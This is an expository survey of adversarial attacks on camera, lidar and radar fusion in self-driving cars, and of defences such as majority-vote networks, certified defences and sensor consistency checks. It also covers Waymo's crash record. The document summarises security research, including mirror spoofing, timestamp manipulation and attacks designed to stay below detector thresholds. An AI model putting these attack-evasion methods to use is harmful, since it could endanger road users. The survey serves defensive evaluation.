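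The defence works best when the inputs overlap. On KITTI, the odd-one-out network gave the right answer at least 93.5% of the time, whether or not there was an attack. On the kitchen videos, where the sound may have little to do with the picture, it recognised clean data as clean only 66.8% of the time. Comparing finished outputs, such as boxes and confidence scores, was less accurate than comparing features in nearly every test.

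An **adaptive attack** is one that the attacker designs with the defence in mind. Yang and colleagues computed their attacks with full knowledge of the complete defended model, so their results are much more informative than a test with attacks prepared for the original model. However, each attack on the images and depth maps took only ten optimisation steps, and training used the same attack method. A longer or different search might find other weaknesses.

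The KITTI result also depends on how independent the three inputs are. The stereo depth map comes from camera images, so a printed pattern in the street could corrupt both the depth map and the ordinary image. The lidar would then be the only correct input, and the odd-one-out network might exclude it. Yang and colleagues attacked each input separately, so their tests don't cover this case.

### When there are only two inputs

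Yang and colleagues limit their method to models with three or more inputs. With only a camera and a lidar, there is no majority to show which one is wrong. The linear example has the same problem, because the noise loss can balance the risk between two sensors but can't identify the bad one.

A two-input network could still learn to recognise signs of tampering within one input, such as features that never appear in natural images. This should help against attacks similar to those in training, but it would do little against false lidar points copied from a real car, because these may look natural.

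The evidence for two-input networks is mixed. Adversarial training often backfired for Wang and colleagues and only partly protected AVOD, but it worked well against the rooftop objects of Tu and colleagues. It probably worked better there because an object on a roof gives the attacker much less freedom than control of the whole image, so training can cover more of the possible attacks. Modality dropout prepares a network for missing sensor data but not for false data.

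For camera and radar, Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating how reliable each sensor is, giving more weight to the more reliable one, and switching to a fallback mode when a sensor degrades badly. They base these proposals on measurements of undefended models and did not build or test the proposed defences. The reliability estimates would also have to stay accurate when an attacker tries to make false data look reliable.

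A defence that relies on a clean sensor cannot help if the attacker corrupts every sensor. Yang et al., in *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), found that attacks on every input of a bird's-eye-view detector succeeded almost completely. Attacks designed for one detector also significantly harmed another with a different design.

### A defence with a proof

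A defence that withstands today's attacks may fail against a better one. A **certified defence** comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input, and its proof covers attacks that alter all of them at once.

The method gives the network only a few randomly chosen pixels from the camera image and a few from the depth image, and the network makes a prediction from these. The method repeats this 100 times with different pixels and takes a majority vote. If the attacker has altered only a few pixels, most samples contain none of them, so most votes stay the same.

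Let $q$ be the probability that a sample contains no altered pixels, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a sample votes for the winning answer and for the runner-up. The attacker can affect at most a share $1-q$ of the votes. In the worst case, all of these move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice that share. Leaving out small corrections, the answer is therefore safe if

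$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-q)$$

If the program picks $k_i$ of the $n_i$ pixels in input $i$ and the attacker has altered $r_i$ of them, then

$$q \approx \left(1-\frac{k_1}{n_1}\right)^{r_1}\left(1-\frac{k_2}{n_2}\right)^{r_2}$$

The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and can give the altered pixels any values. Because the program estimates the probabilities from 100 samples, it has a chance of up to 0.1% of certifying an answer that an attacker could change. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer will stay the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

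The method's main weakness for driving is that it allows for only small attacks. Wang, Fu and colleagues tested it on KITTI road scenes, where each image has 465,750 pixels. The program picked 9,000 pixels from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image. Even if every sample gives the same answer, $q$ must be at least one half. With these settings, the method then allows for changes to no more than about 30 pixels in each image. A patch covering 1% of the camera image would change more than 4,600.

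The limit is less restrictive for lidar because the program picks fewer depth pixels. Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore advise sampling less from whichever input is easier to attack, as long as accuracy on clean data doesn't suffer. If the camera image is intact, the same formula allows up to about 320 altered depth pixels, although the uncertainty from using only 100 samples lowers this considerably. The early lidar-spoofing attacks added up to 200 false points, so this type of guarantee might be useful against small spoofing attacks if each false point alters only one pixel.

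The other task was recognising emotions from video and sound. The method could guarantee correct answers for more than 40% of the test clips when an attacker altered 8 of the 108 image frames and 8 of the 79,380 audio frames. An earlier method, which draws its samples from a single pool of image and audio frames, could guarantee none. When the attacker altered 10 image frames and 10 audio frames, the new method couldn't guarantee any either.

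Neither task is vehicle detection. In the road scenes, the network only labels each pixel as clear road or not. A detector also has to decide how many objects there are and calculate a box for each, and a vote between labels doesn't determine either. Running the network 100 times for every frame would also be an obstacle in a moving vehicle.

*COMMIT* (2024) certifies multi-sensor fusion systems against semantic transformations, which change the scene as a whole, such as by turning an object, rather than changing pixels arbitrarily. It finds that current fusion models are more robust to these transformations than single-sensor models, and that the design of the fusion mechanism affects robustness. This is further evidence of relative robustness, but the certificate doesn't cover adversarial patches because they aren't semantic transformations.

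### Cleaning each input before fusion

Another approach is to remove the attack before the sensors' data are combined. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* calls this input moderation and gives one example for driving, El-Fatyany's *A robust multi-sensor fusion model against adversarial patch attack* (2026). This method cleans each sensor's data separately so that a patch in one input can't corrupt the combined features. According to the survey, which gives no success rates, the method protects three-dimensional fusion detectors and uses nuScenes and KITTI data.

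Unlike the odd-one-out defence, cleaning doesn't need a third sensor, because it looks for signs of an attack within each input. This makes it best suited to patches, which tend to look unlike the rest of an image. The frustum attack would be harder to clean away, because its false points are suspicious mainly for appearing behind a solid car. An attacker who knows the cleaning method could also optimise a patch to survive it, so testing the defence only on ordinary patches would not show that it works.

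Other work changes the fusion step during training. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Sensor Fusion Model Training Via Random Feature Fusion* (2021) uses random feature fusion to train networks that label every part of a scene. Many recent methods with "robust" in their titles do not address attacks. *SB-BEVFusion*, for example, is designed for missing and corrupted sensor data.

### How the trials compare

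| Defence | Threat covered | Tested against an attacker who knows the defence | Cost on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghosh | Random noise or reduced detail in one sensor | Only in later studies, with poor results | 5.6 points for cars of moderate difficulty |
| Yang and colleagues | Optimised changes to one of three inputs | Yes | About 3 points for cars; none on the other two tasks |
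| Wang, Fu and colleagues | A small number of altered pixels or frames in every input | The proof covers any attacker within the limit | Each vote uses about 2% of the camera pixels and 0.2% of the depth pixels |
| El-Fatyany | Patches in one sensor's data | Not stated in the survey | Not stated in the survey |

The odd-one-out defence has the best results on a driving task, but those results apply to an attacker who makes faint changes across one whole input. A printed patch changes a small part of the image by a large amount, and a network trained on one kind of change may not resist the other. Kim and Ghosh, Yang and colleagues, and Wang, Fu and colleagues all altered recorded data in software, and none put a physical object or signal in front of a real sensor. Yang and colleagues list physically realisable attacks and attacks on several inputs at once as future work.

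## Tests of attack detection by comparing sensors

A consistency check raises an alarm when the sensors disagree about the same scene. Unlike robust training, it does not change how the network combines its inputs. Detecting an attack is in theory the easier task, because it takes fewer sensors to detect that one is false than to identify which one. But working sensors also disagree constantly, so the check has to distinguish ordinary disagreements from attacks.

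### How a consistency check works

Suppose the lidar detector reports a car 20 metres ahead, and the vehicle needs to know whether an attacker created it with false laser signals. A check that compares the lidar with the camera goes through six steps:

1. It pairs the lidar scan with the camera image closest to it in time. If the two are 0.1 seconds apart, a car crossing at 15 metres per second will be 1.5 metres out of place.
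2. It uses the sensors' known positions to project the lidar box onto the image. A calibration error of 1 degree shifts the box sideways by about 35 centimetres at this distance.
3. It searches for a camera detection that overlaps the projected box. Some checks also compare raw data, such as lidar distances and details in the image.
4. It scores the disagreement.
5. It compares the score with a threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks and causes more false alarms.
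6. It triggers a response, such as ignoring the car, slowing down or stopping.

The score should depend on how surprising the disagreement is. In the nuScenes data from Cao, Jaber and colleagues, the camera detector missed about 16% of the objects within 10 metres that the lidar detector found, and about half of those beyond 50 metres. For a distant object, a missing camera detection is therefore very weak evidence of an attack.

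Without such an adjustment, a check that flagged every mismatch would flag about ten objects in every frame of these data, even with no attacker present. Better detectors would produce fewer mismatches, but both of these were competent, with mAPs of 55.0 and 65.5 out of 100.

### Comparing detections, motion and physics

LIFE, which Liu and Park published in 2021, compares camera and lidar data directly. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, it has three parts. The first matches camera and lidar detections in the front view. The second tests whether individual details in the camera image fit the distances the lidar measured. The third uses a trained model to predict what each sensor should record next and compares the prediction with the actual data. Liu and Park tested LIFE with a lidar and a stereo camera, but only against naive spoofing. Most fused detectors already resist naive spoofing,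 so the test is weak evidence of how LIFE would perform against informed attackers.

Other checks use rules about how things move. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a system that tests whether an object moves like other members of its class. A neural network predicts the object's class from the shape and motion of the sequence of boxes around it, without using the image inside them. If the camera detector labels the object "person" but the boxes move like those around a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

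On recorded driving, PercepGuard caught up to 99% of attacks with adversarial patches and raised false alarms for at most 5% of genuine objects. Detection fell to 85.6% when attackers who knew about the check also distorted the boxes, for example by making a car's box tall and narrow. Man and colleagues then added the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object, which other sensors can measure. In simulated driving, this raised detection of such attacks to 99%, because a person doesn't keep pace with a fast-moving car, whatever the shape of the box. In physical tests with patterns displayed on a screen or projected, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, some of them designed to evade it.

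These are good results for one kind of attack. PercepGuard detects attacks that cause a tracked object to be misclassified, so it can't detect one that hides a pedestrian completely. A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for everyday driving, because a vehicle that passed 200 objects in an hour would raise about ten false alarms.

SAVIOR, by Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), checks a vehicle's own motion. It uses equations of motion to predict what the sensors should measure after each steering or motor command. Small prediction errors are normal, so it adds up the errors over time:

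$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - b)$$

Here $r_k$ is the gap between the measurement and the prediction at step $k$, and $b$ is an allowance for ordinary error. SAVIOR raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold. With an allowance of 0.1 metres and a threshold of 0.5, a constant gap of 0.4 metres would trigger an alarm at the second step, while a gap of 0.1 metres would never trigger one.

Quinonez and colleagues tested their method, SAVIOR, on drones and a model car. On drones, it detected nearly every attack on the gyroscope, which measures rotation, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. An earlier method with simpler equations had a false-alarm rate of about 40% at a similar detection rate. When the researchers replaced the model car's camera images with false ones that made it drift off its line, SAVIOR raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds.

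They also designed attacks that keep the accumulated error just below the threshold. These never trigger the alarm, so the researchers measured how far such attacks could push the vehicle off course. A 20-second attack on the altitude reading crashed a drone that used the earlier method. A drone that used SAVIOR changed altitude only slightly and recovered afterwards. A good check can therefore limit the damage from attacks that it doesn't detect. But this check relies on equations that closely predict a drone's motion, and no comparable equation predicts whether a pedestrian will appear from behind a van.

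*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks sensor data for consistency over both space and time. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists further variants, such as checking lidar detections against objects found by a stereo camera or against paths predicted by a model. For each of the four main checks, the table shows one attack that it could miss.

| Check | What it compares | An attack it could miss |
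|---|---|---|
| LIFE | Camera data with lidar data | False points in the same direction as a real car |
| PercepGuard | An object's class with its motion | Hiding an object completely |
| PhyScout | Sensor data over space and time | Small changes to timestamps |
| SAVIOR | Measured motion with predicted motion | A false reading that drifts slowly |

### How false alarms add up

A check that runs on 10 frames a second tests 36,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal frames, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Real attacks are presumably very rare. If a vehicle met one in every 10,000 hours of driving, the check would raise 360,000 false alarms for each attack.

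When sensors disagree in one frame, they usually disagree in the next, because the cause is still there. Waiting until the check has flagged several frames in a row therefore prevents fewer false alarms than it would if false flags were independent, in which case it would prevent almost all of them. The table compares independent flags with an invented case in which each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. In both cases the check flags 0.1% of frames overall.

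| Flagged frames required in a row | Time needed | False alarms if frames are independent | False alarms if disagreements persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 36 an hour | 3.6 an hour |
| 3 | 0.3 seconds | 1 in about 28,000 hours | 2.9 an hour |
| 10 | 1 second | practically none | 1.4 an hour |
| 30 | 3 seconds | practically none | 1 in about 6 hours |

The last column counts each unbroken run of flagged frames as one alarm, so it starts lower. To reduce these alarms to one in 1,000 hours, the check would have to wait for 79 flagged frames, or about 8 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the vehicle would travel 110 metres in that time.

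A more promising approach is to ignore disagreements that can't affect the vehicle's driving. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces how a sensor error must persist through fusion, tracking and planning before it causes harm. For a false object to cause hard braking directly, it must appear close to the vehicle, and attackers still find it difficult to create objects within 5 metres of a modern lidar. A false object farther away can have the same effect if it moves and the software predicts that its path will cross the vehicle's. A check could therefore concentrate on nearby objects and those predicted to cross the vehicle's path, and skip most of the ten mismatches per frame. It would still have to handle every harmless disagreement about an object in the vehicle's path.

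A single accuracy figure can hide these problems. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a lidar detector that makes errors in 15.25% of its test frames, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 85% of the time. *TRIM* therefore also measures the false-alarm rate at the setting that catches 95% of errors. The same measure would be useful for attack detection, since attacked frames are a far smaller share of real driving.

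### Mirrors and harmless disagreements

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary mirrors to deceive a lidar. A mirror can redirect a laser pulse to another surface and back. The lidar assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it records a point behind the mirror, at a distance of

$$d = d_{\text{lidar to mirror}} + d_{\text{mirror to surface}}$$

A group of such points can look like a solid object. On a real car running the Autoware driving system, the lidar detector classified one group as a vehicle with 74% confidence, and the car stopped for it. Mirrors also hid a traffic cone by directing the pulses to the ground, so the system recorded free space where the cone stood. The car drove at only 8 kilometres per hour. Its detector used lidar alone, so these trials don't show how a fused detector would respond.

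Yahia and colleagues propose a "fusion consistency monitor" that would flag a lidar object with no match in the camera image, or an obstacle in the image where the lidar records free space. They didn't build or test it, but they explain why a simple version would be dangerous. At night, a camera can miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects clearly, and a monitor that treated the lidar detection as false would delete a correct warning. Reflective road signs cause the opposite disagreement, because they stand out in a camera image but can return few lidar points.

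Waiting for more frames doesn't resolve such disagreements between camera and lidar, because a pedestrian in dark clothing may stay invisible to the camera until the vehicle is very close. Engineers could make the check more tolerant of camera misses in the dark, but an attacker could then create false lidar objects at night with less risk of detection. A lidar object without a camera match can already look like an ordinary camera failure, which helps the mirror attack.

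The camera's output might not contradict the lidar's. Yahia and colleagues describe the false object as visible only to lidar, but a mirror also reflects ordinary light. A camera mounted near the lidar would record a reflection in roughly the same direction, and its detector might report an object there. Determining whether it would requires a test with both sensors.

A sensor that works on a different principle could help identify which sensor is wrong. The researchers added a thermal camera to their vehicle. In its images, the place where the lidar had recorded a vehicle was no warmer than its surroundings, and the mirror hiding the cone appeared as a cool patch on warm asphalt. The thermal images are a useful demonstration, but the study gives no detection or false-alarm rates for them. Objects and the road can reach similar temperatures on hot days, and a car parked for hours may also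 be hard to distinguish.

### False timestamps

The first step of a consistency check relies on timestamps, which an attacker may be able to falsify. Shahriar and colleagues describe one such attack, DejaVu, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. The attacker has to get into the vehicle's internal network, which is much harder than placing an object at the roadside, but doesn't have to change any image or lidar scan. Fusion software commonly pairs data by timestamp without examining the contents, so a false timestamp can cause it to pair a new image with an old scan. Checking the old scan for tampering would find nothing, because the scan is genuine.

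When Shahriar and colleagues delayed both sensors by one frame, BEVFusion's mAP for cars fell by 89%, compared with 66% when they delayed only the lidar. A constant delay of five frames in both sensors reduced a standard measure of tracking accuracy by only 1.4%, because the frames stayed in order, but random delays of up to five frames reduced it by 60.5%.

In a simulator running Autoware, old lidar scans made the vehicle fail to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another scenario, the vehicle braked for a car that had already passed. The researchers also showed on a small network of computers that an attacker could create the mismatches by interfering with the shared clock. They did not try the attack on a real vehicle, where variable network delays could make it less precise.

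They then built a detector for the attack. It converts camera and lidar data into a shared set of features in which matching frames should be similar. It compares each of the last three camera frames with each of the last three lidar frames, which gives a grid of nine similarity scores. A model trained only on normal driving then scores how unusual the grid is. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sample is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5.

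| Attack on timestamps | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.968 | 0.985 |
| Random | 0.918 | 0.881 |

Constant attacks were easier to detect because they disturbed the similarities for longer. Random attacks left some frames correctly matched, so they looked more like ordinary variations in timing.

An AUC of 0.985 doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose 1.5% of normal samples scored higher than every attacked sample, and the other 98.5% scored lower. The AUC would be 0.985, but a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of normal samples would catch no attacks. The real detector's scores surely have a different distribution, but the AUC alone isn't enough to tell how many attacks it would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate. The training and test data also came from the same datasets, and Shahriar and colleagues warn that such detectors may fail in unfamiliar surroundings or against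 attackers who adapt to them.

A check that measures only the similarity between camera and lidar data would also miss an attack that delays both by the same amount, because the two streams would still match. Yet delaying both by one frame did the most damage to object detection. To detect such an attack, the vehicle has to compare the data with something outside the two streams, such as wheel speed, inertial measurements or a secure clock. Shahriar and colleagues recommend all of these, along with cryptographic signatures on the timestamps.

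### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

An attacker who knows that a vehicle checks its sensors for consistency can design an attack that preserves it. The frustum attack does this while falsifying distance, by placing false lidar points in the direction of a real car. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, this attack evades three defences against lidar spoofing: CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher. CARLO looks for laser points that seem to pass through a solid object, and ShadowCatcher looks for objects that cast an implausible shadow in the lidar data. SVF changes the detector, giving each point a confidence score based on the view from the front.

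Researchers at Duke University suggest that the attack would also evade LIFE. This is plausible for LIFE's first part, which matches objects in the front view and so ignores false distances. Evasion is less certain for the second part, because it compares image details with lidar distances. With a stereo camera, that comparison might reveal a nearby false object, because stereo measurements are most precise at short range.

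*FlyTrap* (2025) includes a more recent test against an informed attacker. It attacks systems that use a camera to follow a chosen target, and makes the target appear at a different distance. The attacker optimises one pattern against several networks, such as a tracker, an object detector and a network that estimates body posture, so that their outputs agree. *FlyTrap* sorts existing consistency defences into three classes and explains how the attack could get past each.

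One defence it considers is PhySense, which analyses an object's shape, texture, behaviour and interactions. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), who designed PhySense, had reported that it was resilient to adaptive attacks. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different tasks and attackers, but they show that resilience to one adaptive attack doesn't guarantee resilience to another.

The *FlyTrap* result is weaker evidence against checks that compare a camera with a lidar, because all the networks in that attack process camera images and a single pattern can influence them all. To deceive a camera–lidar check, an attacker must make two different physical measurements agree. The specially shaped cones and coordinated false objects described earlier show that this is possible in principle, but it takes more effort.

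*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes the same limit for messages that vehicles send each other. A vehicle can check a reported position against its own lidar and radar, and PhyScout shows that such comparisons work against GPS spoofing that leaves those sensors alone. The check fails if the attacker also manipulates the sensors that would contradict the message. The proposed remedies are hardware that proves a sensor's output is unaltered, and additional sensors that an attacker would have to attack in a different way. Hardware proof would help against false timestamps or altered files, but not against a mirror, because the sensor accurately records the light that reaches it.

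### Responding to an alarm

An alarm indicates that something may be wrong, but not whether a car detected ahead is real. Braking hard for a car that isn't there could cause an accident. In a simulation by Yahia and colleagues, a vehicle travelling at more than 25 kilometres per hour stopped within about a second for a false object created by a mirror, and the car behind hit it. The collision happened with all three mirror arrangements tested.

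Let $p$ be the probability that the object is real, $M$ the harm from hitting it and $B$ the harm from braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

$$pM > (1-p)B$$

If hitting the object would be 20 times as harmful as braking unnecessarily, the vehicle should brake whenever $p$, the probability that the object is real, is above 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose a consistency check lowers $p$ from 90% to 30%. The vehicle has detected a probable attack, but it should still brake, which is what the attacker wanted.

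Milder responses can reduce the harm from being wrong. Shahriar and colleagues suggest slowing down, leaving more space or reducing the level of automation when confidence in the data is low. Yahia and colleagues suggest lowering the confidence in a suspicious detection, or reducing speed until later readings resolve the conflict. Slowing down early is usually safer than stopping suddenly, and it allows more time to collect sensor readings. Lowering confidence is riskier, because the score for a real pedestrian can fall below the level at which the planning software reacts.

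Removing the false data would avoid this choice if the software could identify that data reliably. *MirrorGuard* (2026) takes this approach to mirror attacks, deleting individual false points from the lidar data. It covers only those attacks, whereas a general consistency check can respond to attacks that nobody has anticipated.

Attackers can also exploit the alarm itself. If a vehicle slows down or stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can disrupt traffic by making one sensor contradict another, without having to create a convincing false object. Even the naive attacks that fusion resists best can do this.

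## What is known about vehicles on public roads

None of the experiments described so far attacked a commercial robotaxi. Researchers test published networks, open-source driving software, or vehicles they have equipped themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about commercial robotaxis.

### How often researchers attack fused systems

Khan and colleagues started with 124 candidate papers and kept 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven of these (15%) examine attacks on a system that combines sensors. Two of the seven concern the vehicle's estimate of its own position, including the GPS attack on Apollo's filter. The other five cover the frustum attack, the camera patches of Cheng and colleagues, the altered cone, the rooftop object of Tu and colleagues, and the reflecting boards of Zhu and colleagues.

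The results are similar in a wider review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, which covers 121 papers from 2015 to 2025, including work on drones and ground robots. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that they list, only four had been tested against sensor fusion. Most published success rates therefore come from systems without fusion, and many of those attacks might fail against a vehicle that uses it.

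The same gap weakens the case for fusion as a defence. Sixteen of the 48 studies propose defences that use several sensors, but Khan and colleagues found that researchers who had fooled one sensor often recommended fusion without testing whether it would stop their attack.

Some of the reasons are practical. An attack on several sensors has to reach all of them at once. This takes expensive equipment and a combination of expertise in optics, signal processing and machine learning that few research groups have. Popular driving simulators can't model a laser pulse entering a lidar in enough detail, and real tests need a closed track, a safety driver and an instrumented car. Only 15 of the 48 studies include any real-world test, and fewer cover varied weather. Zhu and colleagues' drive with a camera, a lidar and a radar is unusual in this respect.

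Khan and colleagues also found no study of slow attacks, such as malware that shifts a lidar's calibration a little each week. This is a significant gap in the research because robotaxis stay in service for years.

### From a detection error to a driving error

A detector's mistake doesn't always change how the vehicle drives. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) called the shortage of whole-system tests especially critical. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that little research explains why some attacks fool a network without affecting the vehicle.

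Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that the ordinary logic of Baidu's Apollo driving software can limit some attacks. In one physical attack, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that small errors in its detected position would make prediction software expect the car to move. Apollo may not predict a path for an object that moves too slowly, in which case the error would have no further effect. Several studies have also attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo relies mainly on lane information.

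The same kind of logic can also make a small error worse. Apollo and Autoware are both less likely to match a new detection to an existing track if the class has changed. Zhang, Luo and colleagues simulated the effect with a different tracker on nuScenes data. They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. Although the car stayed in view, the tracker dropped its track and started a new one, which was too short for the software to predict the car's path.

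An attack's success rate against a detector can be higher or lower than its success rate against the whole vehicle. The difference depends on details that researchers can read in Apollo's source code but not in a commercial company's.

### Research systems and commercial ones

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in an August 2026 talk that each kind of sensor on Waymo's vehicles has its own processing system and that the software then fuses the results, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*. An older article, IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, reports that Waymo drives only on streets it has already mapped with laser scans. The table compares these disclosures with the systems in the attack studies.

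| | Systems in the attack studies | Waymo's vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Often one lidar and one to six cameras | 29 cameras, 6 radars and 5 lidars, by a 2022 count |
| Fusion | Design published | Separate processing for each kind of sensor, then fusion |
| When sensors disagree | A published rule, or learned weights that researchers can test | Not widely accessible to researchers |
| Maps | Rarely part of a detector test | Detailed maps made in advance |

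Dolgov's description fits both late fusion and feature-level fusion, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's lidar could still report a pedestrian hidden from the cameras by a patch.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which makes false returns harder to insert. Results from older lidars therefore probably overstate how easy spoofing would be today, although researchers have published attacks on some models with these defences.

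It is less clear how much protection companies get from keeping their systems secret. Khan and colleagues found that most attacks on lidar and radar assume full knowledge of the target, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that attacks designed without such knowledge are usually weaker. But the 2024 taxonomy classifies nearly all the whole-system attacks it covers as black-box, and warns against relying on concealment. The reviews cover different sets of papers and may define knowledge differently, since an attacker can know a detector in detail without knowing the rest of the vehicle. Secrecy makes an attack harder if it requires knowledge of the network, which the frustum attack does not, but nobody outside the companies can say how much harder.

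### The dispute between Waymo and Tesla

As of November 2026, Tesla relied on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other developers combined several kinds of sensor (Weißenberg, 2026, *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*).

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued for years that extra sensors can do harm. When Tesla was dropping radar in 2021, he asked which sensor to believe when radar and vision disagree, and answered that vision is much more precise, according to *Tesla all in for computer vision*. In August 2025 he extended the argument to lidar, claiming that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" because it is unclear which sensor the car should trust (Electrek, 2025). As evidence, he said that Waymo's cars can't drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

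According to Carscoops, Dolgov favors more sensors because he thinks cameras may be enough to match human drivers but not to become much safer than them. He argues that with weak sensing, safety stops improving too early. One of his examples is a dust storm in Phoenix in which the cameras captured almost nothing but lidar could still identify a pedestrian. Later that month, Waymo called the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Lambert (2026) interpreted this as a criticism of Tesla.

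Both companies are talking about ordinary safety. The dust storm is good evidence that lidar can help when a camera is blinded, a situation the benchmarks of failed sensors also cover. But an attacker's image can do more harm than a blank one, so a vehicle could handle the dust storm well and still be vulnerable to a patch.

Musk's question matters for security because no fixed rule can always pick the right one of two conflicting sensors, and a camera-only car is immune to lidar spoofing. But removing the lidar also removes evidence that the camera might be wrong. If a patch hides a pedestrian from a camera-only car, the car has no other kind of sensor to check the image against. Multi-sensor designs such as Waymo's and Mobileye's have at least a chance of detecting the error.

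Which car is easier to attack therefore depends on the attacker's method and on how the fused car resolves conflicts between its sensors. A fair comparison would require testing the same attacks on both companies' current vehicles. Weißenberg reports that neither approach reliably recognises unusual situations, and an attacker who uses an adversarial object creates such a situation deliberately.

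### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares the crash record of its driverless cars, over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, with that of human drivers. The analysis covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts crashes regardless of fault. Fortune reported on it in November 2026. The first two columns of figures below come from Waymo's analysis, and the last two are calculated from them.

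| Type of crash | Fewer crashes than human drivers | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | about 185 | about 1,026 |
| Airbag deployed | 357 | 82% | about 78 | about 435 |
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% | about 3 | about 58 |

An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles than for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).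 In Austin it was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study used crashes serious enough to report to the police, so its rates aren't directly comparable with Waymo's injury figures.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in most of these cities. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from fusion, because a Waymo car also has no driver who could be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, and it drives on streets the company has chosen and mapped.

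A comparison with driverless cars that use only cameras would be more informative, but there is too little data. In August 2026, Carscoops put the total for Tesla's driverless cars at 380,000 miles. Human drivers would have one or two injury crashes in that distance at the rate implied by Waymo's analysis, about 3.8 per million miles. The expected number at Waymo's own rate is about 0.3. A record with no injury crashes could therefore come from a car as safe as Waymo's or from one no safer than a human driver. Even with enough miles, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the two companies' cars also differ in software, maps and routes.

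### Why crash rates say little about attacks

Suppose attackers target a fleet $a$ times per million miles, and a share $s$ of these attacks causes an injury crash. The attacks then add $a \times s$ injury crashes per million miles. Crash data can put a limit on this product but can't be used to work out $a$ and $s$ separately. Only $s$ measures how well the vehicle resists attack.

For Waymo, the product is at most about 0.7, its rate of injury crashes from all causes. So attackers have not been causing large numbers of injury crashes in this fleet. But the vehicles could still have very poor resistance to attack. If someone attacked once every 100 million miles and 90% of attacks injured somebody, there would have been two or three such crashes in 270 million miles. Waymo's reduction would round to 82% with or without them. If nobody has attacked the fleet, the data contain no information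 about $s$.

Past attack rates are also a poor guide to future ones because people can copy an attack that has worked, whereas a crash caused by mud on a lens doesn't make muddy lenses more common. If many cars run the same software, a pattern that fools one of them may fool the others.

### The record of real attacks

Official crash reports are of limited use for finding attacks. Waymo (2025) bases its crash data on reports that companies file under a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Khan and colleagues count 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that total doesn't distinguish attacks from accidents. A count of crashes would also leave out an attack that made a car stop in its lane without hitting anything, as several of the creation attacks did in tests.

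Even after a crash, an attack could be hard to recognise. A hiding attack leaves a record of an object that the detector missed, but detectors also miss objects when there is no attack. Investigators would need the raw sensor data, which the company holds. They might also need the patch or object used in the attack, but the attacker could have taken it away, and false laser or radio signals leave nothing at the roadside.

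The two large reviews can't establish whether anyone has deliberately fooled several sensors of a commercial vehicle in public traffic, or how often people have tried, because they are based on searches for research papers, not for police reports, regulators' files or news. Khan and colleagues searched academic databases such as Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues searched Google Scholar and the computer-science index DBLP.
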